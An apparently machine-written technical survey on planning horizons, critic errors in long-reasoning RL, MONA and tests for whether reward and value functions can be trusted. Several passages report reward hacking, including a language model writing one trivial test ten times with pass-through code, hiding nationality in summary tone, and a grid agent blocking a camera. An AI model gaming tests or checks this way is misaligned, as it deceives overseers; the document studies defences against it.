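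Game programs traditionally use minimax search, which assumes that the program picks the move with the highest value and the opponent picks the one with the lowest. Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that for an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes the program's choices more and more random, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

In the simplest game of this class, every position offers two moves. In a winning position, one move keeps the win and the other loses it, while in a losing position both moves lose. Suppose the program labels leaves as won or lost with 90% accuracy and independent errors, and breaks ties at random. We can then calculate its chance of finding the winning move by following the errors up the tree.

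| Depth of search | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right move | 90% | 86% | 77% | 67% | 59% | 53% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy first falls in losing positions, because the program must label both moves correctly to recognise one. If it labels each move with 90% accuracy, it gets both right 81% of the time. As these mistakes spread up the tree, the two moves at the top more often receive the same value, and the program has to guess between them.

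Beal discovered the effect independently, and Nau (1983) lists Pearl among those who investigated it soon afterwards. It was puzzling that chess programs weren't affected. There are several explanations, and more than one can be true.

The simplest explanation is that neighbouring positions in real games resemble each other. A player who is a queen ahead is still a queen ahead after most moves, so a good position tends to lead to many good ones. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes earlier models in which each move adds to or subtracts from a running score. Positions that follow from the same position then have similar values, and this was enough to remove the pathology.

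Real games also end at different depths. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that the effect disappears if each position has a high enough chance of being final, presumably because the search then finds many results that are certain. As a third explanation, *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) argues that minimax avoids the problem if the values of positions are real numbers instead of just wins and losses, even if the positions don't resemble each other.

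Nau, Luštrek and colleagues brought these ideas together in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). They found situations in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle where looking further ahead made decisions worse. The 8-puzzle has only one player, so the effect doesn't require an opponent. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, the paper found the effect strongest when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions have little in common and the evaluation function takes only a few distinct values.

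Nguyen and Ramanujan found the same problem in Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. This method averages the results of many simulated continuations instead of taking strict maximums and minimums. They proved that in an artificial game where every wrong move loses, searching more can make the method choose worse moves even if it evaluates every position perfectly. The proof requires an extreme exploration setting that spreads the search almost evenly over good and bad moves. The proportion of winning positions deep in the tree is then nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, so the averages for the two moves hardly differ. They also found the effect in experiments under a wide range of other conditions.

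A program that could search to the end of the game would avoid all of these errors, because its leaf values would be the actual results.

### Critics for long chains of thought

Many methods for training language models use a critic, a second network that estimates the value of an unfinished response. Mathematics training with a single reward for the final answer usually uses no discounting, and the critic may have to estimate values across thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

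The standard method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It makes a token more likely if its estimated advantage is positive. To estimate the advantage, PPO starts from the temporal-difference error at each token,

reward + V(next token) − V(current token)

and adds up these errors from the current token to the end, multiplying each one by a further factor of λ. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping, which leaves the final reward minus the current value. At the usual setting of λ = 0.95, the sum is less noisy but depends much more on the critic.

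Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that ordinary PPO made a language model worse at mathematics. The model's responses quickly became shorter, and it stopped reasoning at length. They traced this to two faults in the critic.

The first came from the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores, and the shorter they are, the lower the score. As a critic, it therefore assigns rising values as the response gets longer, even if the reasoning is making no progress. Leaving out the final reward, if the value rises by 0.001 per token, the temporal-difference errors add up to an advantage of about 0.02 for tokens far from the end, but only 0.001 for one just before it. Yuan and colleagues measured this bias towards early tokens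 and concluded that it caused the responses to shrink.

The second fault was in how the critic learned. With λ = 0.95, the weight of the final reward in a token's training target shrinks by 5% for every token between that token and the end. A hundred tokens from the end, the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Nearly all of the target consists of the critic's own estimates for later tokens, so the critic corrects its values for early tokens very slowly.

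Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes. Before the main training, the critic learns from the final rewards of responses written by the language model, which stays fixed. During the main training, the critic uses λ = 1 and the policy keeps a lower λ. Yuan and colleagues tested the changes on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with a 32-billion-parameter model and responses of up to about 8,000 tokens.

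- Ordinary PPO scored 5.6%.
- Pretraining the critic without using separate values of λ gave 29.4%.
- Both changes together gave 41.9%.
- GRPO, which has no critic and compares each response with others to the same problem, scored 35.8%.

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, appears to take its starting score from the shorter limit and its final score from the longer one.

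The policy scored about the same with λ at 0.95 and 0.99, but about 12 points lower at λ = 1. Noise in the full return seems to hurt the policy more than the critic. The score was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop at 150 steps to overfitting.

A month later, a team at the same company, ByteDance, published *VAPO* (2025), which keeps both changes and also adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of the response:

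λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

The sum of temporal-difference errors then extends over roughly the next 5% of the response, whatever its length. λ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Early tokens still receive almost none of the final reward directly, since its weight at the first token is about two in a billion, so their training signal depends heavily on the critic's accuracy.

The researchers removed one change at a time to measure its effect on the 2024 AIME.

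| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without the length adjustment | 45 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| DAPO, a method with no critic | 50 |

Removing any one of VAPO's other four changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points, so the three that concern value estimates mattered most. Three runs of the full method all had peak scores of 60 or 61.

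These results come from one company and mainly from one exam with only 30 problems a year, so the size of the lead over methods without a critic is uncertain. But the collapse of ordinary PPO is too large to be an artifact of the test. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, still lists the accuracy of the value function among VAPO's open problems.

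In both studies a program checked the final answers, so the reward was nearly perfect, but value errors alone could still ruin the training. The repairs only help the critic predict the reward it receives more accurately, so they wouldn't correct a faulty reward.

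## Shortening the planning horizon

A designer who can't correct a faulty reward can still limit how far ahead the agent adds it up. The agent then plans with a discount factor γ smaller than the task's discount factor, γ′, though γ′ still defines the true value of its behaviour. Reward errors accumulate over fewer steps, but the agent also gives less weight to real rewards far in the future.

Either problem can affect the robot in the three-cell corridor. Suppose γ′ = 0.9 and the faulty wall sensor registers 0.12 for every bump. The table compares the robot's two plans in cell 1.

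| Planning γ | Proxy value of walking to the charger | Proxy value of bumping the wall forever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.17 | Stays at the wall |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Charges |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.40 | Charges |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.20 | Stays at the wall |

The robot charges, with zero regret, if γ is between about 0.48 and 0.82. A smaller γ discounts the charger's reward too much, while a larger one lets the repeated error accumulate enough to change the robot's choice.

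More generally, suppose an agent can collect an error δ at every step by standing still, or walk n steps to a single reward of 1. It walks if

δ < γⁿ⁻¹(1 − γ)

The right-hand side is largest when the effective horizon equals n, the number of steps to the goal. For the corridor, this means γ = 2/3, which tolerates errors of up to 0.148. For a goal 100 steps away, it means γ = 0.99, which tolerates errors of only up to 0.0037. To choose the best horizon, the designer needs to know roughly how far away the goal is, and even that horizon gives little protection if the goal is distant.

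In the worst case, shortening the horizon does not reduce the loss. In the earlier example, the true rewards are 0 and 2ε and the proxy reward is ε for both actions, so the agent may choose the action with true reward 0 at any γ. It then loses 2ε/(1−γ′), the same as if it had planned over the full horizon. Whether planning less far ahead helps therefore depends on where the errors come from.

### Models learned from little data

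Most of the research concerns errors due to scarce data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that estimate the transition probabilities from a few samples and plan as if the estimates were exact. Such an agent can overfit, choosing a policy because of chance patterns in its data.

A smaller γ limits overfitting by reducing the number of policies the agent could end up with. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so if the agent knows the rewards and there are no ties, one policy is best whatever the data suggest about transitions. As γ rises, more policies become best under some set of transition probabilities. For γ close to 1 there are at least

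(number of actions)^(number of states − 2)

of them. With ten states and two actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments of that size, with γ′ = 0.99. The agent learned its model from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps each. In a typical environment, regret fell and then rose as γ increased. The best γ, averaged over all environments, rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65.

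They found a similar pattern when the model was correct but the agent could only simulate a limited number of continuations before each move. On the RockSample benchmark, the score peaked at an intermediate search depth. The best depth increased as the number of simulations went from 5,000 to 20,000 and then to 100,000.

The random environments favour short horizons. Each action leads to one of five states, chosen at random from the ten, so its effects probably wear off within a few steps and an agent that plans only a few steps ahead misses little. An agent with a single distant goal would lose much more from a short horizon.

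The designer also has to choose γ without knowing the true regret. Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, planned with a model learned from two of them, and evaluated the resulting policy at γ′ in a model learned from the third. They repeated this for each part and each candidate γ, and the γ they selected was close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. But cross-validation can't detect a fault that affects all the data. If the wall sensor registers 0.12 in all three parts, a policy that keeps the robot at the wall scores best in the evaluation at γ′ = 0.9.

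### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

When an agent infers its reward from an expert's behaviour, γ affects both the inferred reward and the plan. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to this case. Let the rewards lie between 0 and R, and let N be the number of demonstrated steps. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − p,

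regret ≤ 2R/(1−γ)² × √(L/(2N)) + R × (γ′−γ)/[(1−γ′)(1−γ)]

where L is essentially the logarithm of (number of states × number of policies that can be best at γ)/p.

The first term comes from having too few demonstrations. It contains the effective horizon twice because the error in the inferred reward can be as large as a value, and planning then accumulates that error over the horizon. This term shrinks with more demonstrations and grows with γ. The second term is the error from planning over a shorter horizon. It equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons, so it disappears when γ = γ′.

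Because the terms change in opposite directions, their sum can be lowest at some γ below γ′. This happens only because the bound on the reward error grows with γ. For a proxy with a fixed error ε, their Theorem 4.6 replaces the first term with 2ε/(1−γ). Lengthening the effective horizon by one step then adds 2ε to the first term and subtracts R from the second. The bound is therefore lowest at the full horizon unless ε is more than half of R.

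The theorem's bound is also very loose. Cutting γ from 0.99 to 0.9 shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 10 and makes the second term 90R. Since no value can exceed 100R, the bound is useful only if the first term is below 10R. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves in each, getting the first term that low takes about 29,000 demonstrated steps, if nearly every policy can be optimal and p = 0.05.

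Two parts of the argument are doubtful as well. The first is the claim that only one policy can be best at γ = 0. For this to hold, the learner would have to know in advance which action has the highest immediate reward in each state, but the reward is what it is trying to infer. If the reward can vary, any policy can be best at any γ. The second is the proof, which shows only that some reward consistent with the demonstrations is close to the true one, while the learning method may return a different one.

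The experiments are better evidence. They used two standard inference methods on four grid tasks with γ′ = 0.99. Two tasks had rewards at only a few goals, and in the other two the reward in each cell depended on nearby objects. For every task and every amount of data, the γ that best reproduced the expert's choices was below 0.99. When demonstrations were limited, the number of mistakes usually fell as γ rose, up to a point, and then climbed sharply.

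The best γ was high when data were scarcest, because a long horizon helps to extend a few demonstrations to cells the expert never visited. It fell with a moderate amount of data and then rose again, whereas for learned transition models it had simply risen with the amount of data. Cross-validation found values of γ that did almost as well as those chosen with access to the expert's action in every cell.

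Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu counted the cells where the learned policy chose a different action from the expert, but did not measure the value lost. Their count treats a step into an endless loop the same as a step onto a different but equally short route, as one mistake. The results therefore show that a shorter horizon helps an agent imitate the expert, but not how much more true reward it earns.

### When the environment allows a short horizon

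Any environment with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor above which the best policy stops changing. Lefebvre and Durand call this the Blackwell discount factor and use it as the benchmark for shorter horizons. If the reward is correct, planning with a γ larger than this gains nothing. In the three-cell corridor with a correct reward, any γ above 0 is enough, because walking to the charger is always better than waiting. But with the faulty sensor, the robot stays at the wall at γ = 0.3.

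Their bound on the loss from short-sighted planning with a faulty model has two parts. One part depends on the environment in the same way as the bound for a correct model. The other part takes the loss that the faulty model causes at γ and multiplies it by

(1−γ)/(1−γ_B)

where γ_B is the Blackwell discount factor. If the only fault is a reward error of up to ε, the loss at γ is at most 2ε/(1−γ), so the product is at most 2ε/(1−γ_B). The planning γ cancels, just as it made no difference to the agent choosing between two actions with the same proxy reward.

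Lefebvre and Durand also studied agents that can't fully observe their state. They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and made groups of states look identical to the agent. The fewer states the agent could tell apart, the lower the Blackwell discount factor tended to be. An agent that couldn't tell any states apart lost nothing by planning with γ = 0.

They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98. With exact sensors, 0.98 worked best. With slightly noisy sensors, a shorter horizon could do better, and with very noisy sensors no discount factor worked. So a horizon that suits a simulator may be too long for a real machine with worse sensors.

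### One step ahead, with a forecast

Shortening the horizon can remove a distant goal from the agent's calculation along with the errors. A forecast of long-term value can restore it. To speed up learning, the agent in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) learns over a shorter horizon and uses a prior guess for the value of rewards beyond it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a similar construction to prevent reward hacking. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

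r̂(s, a) + f(s, a)

where f is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written function or another model, but the forecast must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from a series of steps, at least two of which are needed together. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the final reward back to the steps that prepared for it. MONA trains each step only on its own reward and the overseer's forecast. A preparatory step therefore brings no benefit unless the overseer considers it useful, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack.

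The clearest test is a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The proxy reward is 1 for each box, minus 0.01 for each step. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and collect a proxy reward of 2 before step penalties, but the true reward for the second box is −1.

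Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps the agent optimised over, from one to the full length of a run. They took the forecast from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended and added different amounts of random noise.

- With an exact forecast, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and longer horizons made hacking more likely.
- With a noisier forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.
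- With no forecast, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided hacking better than with a very noisy forecast.

In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer who hasn't discovered a hack doesn't know how many steps it takes, and so can only guess which horizon is safe.

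### Writing tests and reviewing loans

In the second experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to solve programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

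After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, every test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the code returned its input unchanged. Later, the model wrote code that always returned a fixed answer.

MONA used the same rewards but did not pass the reward for the code back to the tests. The score for the tests served as the forecast. Across ten training runs of each method, the MONA model earned less proxy reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The model already programmed well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. This makes the setting artificial, but both methods were tested in the same setting.

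In a third experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made a decision using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, but MONA did not.

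Hacking returned when the researchers based the forecast on actual outcomes. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the forecast. The model then learned to write summaries that steered the copy towards the rewarded decision. Such a forecast can therefore bring hacking back even when the agent optimises only one step ahead.

### A learned overseer

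The forecast in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which no designer will have for a new task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried a learned overseer instead. One classifier estimated the chance that a state and action belonged to intended behaviour, and another the chance that they belonged to hacking. The agent's reward was the difference between the two estimates.

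| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from reference results released with the original code, not from new training runs. In the third row, the agent didn't hack, but it also rarely did the task.

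The learned overseer may have prevented hacking, or it may merely have failed to teach the agent anything. An agent that can't reliably push one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and push in two. The best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. Heath notes that longer training could either improve performance or cause hacking to return.

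### Costs and limits

MONA's main drawback is that the agent learns only strategies whose steps look useful to the overseer. In a 2016 match, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA could have learned it. They intend the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems that existed when they wrote.

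The agent can still do better than its overseer. If the forecast gives the value of continuing with the overseer's policy, the one-step agent does at least as well as that policy from every state. This is the policy improvement theorem. Its guarantee applies to the reward the agent receives, so it does not protect against a faulty r̂.

Errors in the forecast also add up, because the agent acts on it at every step. Singh and Yee's upper bound on a greedy agent's regret is 19.8 when the forecast of state values is off by up to 0.1 and the true discount factor is 0.99. MONA still prevents the agent from searching for long sequences of actions that exploit those errors together.

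MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A model could also flatter a user in a single reply. The agent still has an incentive to make its action look better to the overseer than it is. How much MONA prevents therefore depends on what counts as a step, and a designer has to make each step small enough to evaluate.

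Removing the incentive for multi-step hacking also doesn't guarantee that it won't occur. A model may have picked up the tendency elsewhere, or a short-sighted agent may complete the first half of a hack by chance and then see the rest within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return.

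### Why value in the reward can be safe

MONA deliberately adds long-term value to the reward. In the three-state example by Marklund and colleagues, doing so made the agent stay at the instrumental goal forever and earn the worst possible true reward. The difference is that a MONA agent maximizes only the reward for the current step, while the agent in the example sums rewards over many steps.

With M = 20 and p = 1/100 as before, the relative values are 18.6 at the instrumental goal and 19.8 at the terminal goal. Suppose an agent optimises one step ahead, scoring each action by the true reward plus the value of the next state. At the instrumental goal, moving scores −1 + 19.8 = 18.8 and staying scores −1 + 18.6 = 17.6, so the agent moves. It also moves in the common state, since a 1% chance of reaching the instrumental goal is better than none. It therefore follows the best policy throughout.

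Farquhar and colleagues prove the general result that a one-step agent with a correct reward and an exact forecast is optimal, because each action's score is then its Q* value.

Now suppose the agent adds up the same scores over three steps, starting at the instrumental goal.

| Plan | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move at once | 18.8 | 20 | 0.2 | 39.0 |
| Stay once, then move | 17.6 | 18.8 | 20 | 56.4 |

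The agent stays, intending to move at the next step. If it replans at every step, it reaches the same conclusion each time and never leaves, receiving a true reward of −1 per step. Each score already includes the value of the future, so adding several scores counts much of the same future more than once.

The agent can look further ahead without this double counting in two ways. It can add up the rewards for several steps and add the value only once, at the end, as in a search with leaf values. Farquhar and colleagues propose this for MONA with longer horizons. The forecast can instead be the change in value, V(next state) − V(current state), so that the intermediate values cancel when summed over several steps, as in potential-based shaping. Staying at the instrumental goal then scores −1 each time, while every step of the best policy scores 0.19 on average, so the agent moves at any horizon.

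Neither repair helps if r̂ contains a multi-step hack. Once the horizon is long enough to cover both steps, the agent again has a reason to block the camera in order to push in the second box.

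## Testing whether a value function can be trusted

An agent that plans over a long horizon needs values that are right for the true reward. The natural check is to compute the Bellman residual, which is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation at a given state and action. A residual of zero everywhere means that the values fit the reward the agent received, but not that this reward was correct.

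### A perfect fit to the wrong reward

The table gives the values of the robot with the faulty wall sensor after it has solved its proxy exactly at γ = 0.9.

| Cell | Computed value | Bellman residual | Proxy return the robot collects | True return the robot collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This value function passes every test that uses the proxy. If the designer put the true reward into the Bellman equation instead, the residual would equal δ at every state and action, which is 0.12 for bumping the wall and 0 elsewhere. The designer can't run this test, because they are using a proxy for a true reward they can't compute.

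Any set of Q-values satisfies the Bellman equation for some reward. Xu uses this fact to prove that policies can jump, and gives the formula for the reward in question:

implied reward = Q(s, a) − γ × expected value of [ max Q(next state) ]

If the transition probabilities are known, a designer can also use the formula to check a learned Q-function by computing the reward that function implies for each step. A reward of 0.12 for bumping a wall is easier to recognize as strange than a value of 1.2 for cell 1.

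The residual is a poor guide to value error even when the reward is correct. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that for a fixed policy, the value error equals the effective horizon times the average residual, weighted by occupancy. Small residuals of the same sign therefore add up just as reward errors do. If γ = 0.99 and every estimate is too high by 1, the two sides of the Bellman equation are too high by 1 and 0.99, so the residual is only 0.01. If the estimates are instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the average absolute residual is about 1. An average absolute residual of 1 is compatible with an average absolute value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

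Gaps in the data make a small Bellman residual an even less reliable sign of accurate values. Suppose one state leads to another, all rewards are 0, and the data contain only the step between them. At γ = 0.99, estimates of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second give that step a residual of 0, although both true values are 0. On standard benchmark tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues found that minimising the residual directly gave smaller residuals but less accurate values than an iterative method.

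### An error budget

The regret bound of 2ε/(1−γ) also gives an error budget: to guarantee regret of at most R, the designer must keep ε at or below R(1−γ)/2. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the largest acceptable regret is 1, ε can be at most 0.005.

Errors in the transition model use up the same budget. Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that plans with estimated transitions and correct rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most a share τ of the probability at each step, then

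regret ≤ 2γτ / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−τ))]

| γ | Largest ε for a regret of 1, correct transitions | Largest τ for a regret of 1, correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |

A designer who is unsure of both has to divide the budget between them.

Nobody can measure ε by sampling. If a designer checks the reward at 3,000 steps drawn at random from the data and finds no error above 0.005, they can be 95% confident that larger errors affect at most about 0.1% of the steps in the data. But optimisation changes which steps the policy visits, and the optimised policy may spend all its time in that 0.1%. The budget is therefore more useful for rejecting a reward than for approving one. For example, if two careful judges regularly differ by 0.05 when they score the same step, their scores can't support this guarantee at γ = 0.99.

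### Scoring the optimised policy

A more direct check is to run the optimised policy, score the runs by the true reward, and compare the result with the proxy return. For the robot with two halls, a single run would have exposed the fault, because the annexe earns no true reward. The runs have to be long enough to cover most of the discount weight. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps account for only 63% of it, and reaching 99% takes about 460 steps.

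This check detects places that the proxy overrates, but not places that it underrates. Suppose the proxy is correct for the annexe, but gives 0.4 per step to a third hall whose true reward is 1 per step. The robot chooses the main hall and gets 50 less return than it would in the third hall. The check doesn't detect this loss because the proxy and true returns are equal in the main hall. If the measured overrating is zero, the worst-case regret falls from 2ε/(1−γ) only to ε/(1−γ), because the proxy may still underrate the best policy.

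In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) raise two further objections. A bad result may come from a failure of training rather than the reward, and a reward that gives good results in one environment may not do so in another. Suppose people prefer state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

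Detecting rare disasters takes many runs. After 300 runs without one, the chance of a disaster per run could still be about 1%. The method also requires that people can recognise a good outcome and that the test runs are safe.

### Changing the reward and solving again

A designer can also adjust the proxy reward slightly, recompute the plan and see whether it changes. If adjustments smaller than the likely reward error change the plan, the plan is unreliable.

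Random changes are a weak test because they largely cancel along a path. The most damaging change of size x raises the reward by x wherever a rival plan spends more time than the current one, and lowers it by x wherever the rival spends less. The rival then overtakes when

x > (1−γ) × (current plan's lead in proxy value) / (total difference in occupancy)

For the robot with the faulty sensor in cell 1, the value of bumping the wall forever exceeds that of walking to the charger by 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The occupancies of the two plans differ by 1.271 in total, leaving out the time after the run ends, when there is no reward to change. A reward error of about 0.031 can therefore flip the plan, so a designer who trusts the sensor only to within 0.05 shouldn't rely on it.

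However, a plan can be stable and wrong. If the sensor registered 1 for every bump, the lead would grow to 9.19 and the plan would flip only at 0.72, so the larger error would make the bad plan look more robust. The test also raises false alarms when options are nearly tied. At the junction with two nearly equal roads, a change of 0.0005 flips the plan, but taking the wrong road loses almost no value.

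### Looking for loops

Reward errors do the most harm when the agent can collect them repeatedly, so one test is to search for loops with high proxy reward per step. The search requires the proxy and either the transition probabilities or a large set of recorded runs. A person then reviews the loops and flags as suspicious those that achieve nothing. A loop with a positive total can be legitimate, as when a robot repeatedly charges and goes back to work.

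A loop that yields δ per step is worth more than a plan of value V when δ is greater than (1−γ)V. In the corridor, the threshold for cell 1 is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, which the faulty sensor's reward of 0.12 exceeds. In the three-state example by Marklund and colleagues, the search would flag the policy of staying at the instrumental goal.

Adding up the rewards around a loop without discounting can miss a fault. The corridor's designer left γ out of the shaping term, which created a loop with an undiscounted total of zero but a proxy value of 2.6. It is safer to compute the discounted value of repeating the loop forever and compare it with the values of other plans from the same state.

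The search is easy when there are few states. It is much harder in large environments, where an agent seldom returns to exactly the same state, and for language models, which never do. In these cases, the designer has to look for repeated patterns instead and decide which differences between states to ignore.

### Training a fresh agent

When an agent and its reward model learn together, the agent's good behaviour is weak evidence that the reward is right, because the reward model only has to be accurate in the states the agent visited during training. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) therefore froze the learned reward, trained new agents on it from scratch and scored them by the true reward.

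An experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, varied how much the original agent trained between rounds of data collection, with total training ranging from 1 million to 8 million steps and the number of comparisons held fixed. More training made the original agent better but the fresh agents worse. This is probably because a skilled agent produces mostly good runs, so the reward model's training data contains little of the clumsy behaviour that every new agent starts with.

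A second task had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent rarely went outside that room, so the data hardly constrained the learned reward there, and the network sometimes assigned high rewards to outside states. With a single reward network, some fresh agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as the original. The five networks made different mistakes outside the inner room, so their average had lower peaks. The original agent performed about the same with one network as with five, so its performance didn't reveal this difference.

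The test needs a true reward to score the new agents, or people who can judge them. It also reveals only the faults that those agents discover. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied it to repaired proxy rewards for controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic and managing blood glucose. New agents trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in all three tasks, but in the glucose task performance got worse when they trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper sensibly recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as the repair, though a reward that works only with a limit on training is still faulty.

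### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who has a trustworthy reward for comparison can measure how far the proxy is from it without training any agent. A useful distance must ignore differences in shaping and scale, which can make ε very large without changing the best policy.

Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), does this in two steps. The first replaces each reward r(s, a, s′) with

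r(s, a, s′) + average of [ γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′) ]

where S, A and S′ are a random state, action and next state, drawn independently. If someone adds a shaping term, r(s, a, s′) gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The first term in the brackets then contains −γΦ(s′) and the second contains +Φ(s), so both parts cancel. The leftover averages of Φ cancel too. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which removes the effect of scale. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

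Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1−γ)

K is at least 1, and it is large if the chosen transitions under-represent those the two optimal policies make. Even with K = 1, a true reward of size 1 and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 requires a distance of at most 1/1,600, which corresponds to a correlation of at least about 0.9999992. The long horizon makes the guarantee almost impossible to use, although a small distance still predicted good results in the paper's experiments.

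*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out another weakness of EPIC. EPIC draws states independently, so it evaluates a learned reward on transitions far from the reward's training data, where the scores are unreliable. The paper's alternative, DARD, takes the environment's transitions into account but has no regret bound.

The STARC measures of Skalse and colleagues also use the environment's transitions. One version replaces each reward with

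expected value of [ r(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s) ]

for some fixed policy π, where each reward function has its own V^π. This is the advantage of the action over following π. It removes shaping, and also any reshuffling of reward among possible next states that leaves the expected reward unchanged. Dividing by the overall size of the result removes scale. The table applies this to the corridor at γ = 0.9, taking always stepping right as π and half the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

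| Proxy | ε | STARC distance | Regret in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for the charger instead of 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping with potentials 0, 5 and 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 for every bump | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.12 for every bump | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| −1 for the charger instead of 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |

Skalse and colleagues prove both an upper and a lower bound on the true value lost by switching to a policy that scores higher under the proxy. Measured as a fraction of the gap in true value between the best and worst policies, the loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the proxy and the true reward. For some such switch, the loss is also no less than a smaller constant times that distance. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. Its bound on the loss depends on the size of the true reward, which can be large even when every policy earns nearly the same return.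 Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, because actions may have no effect in some of them. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment first.

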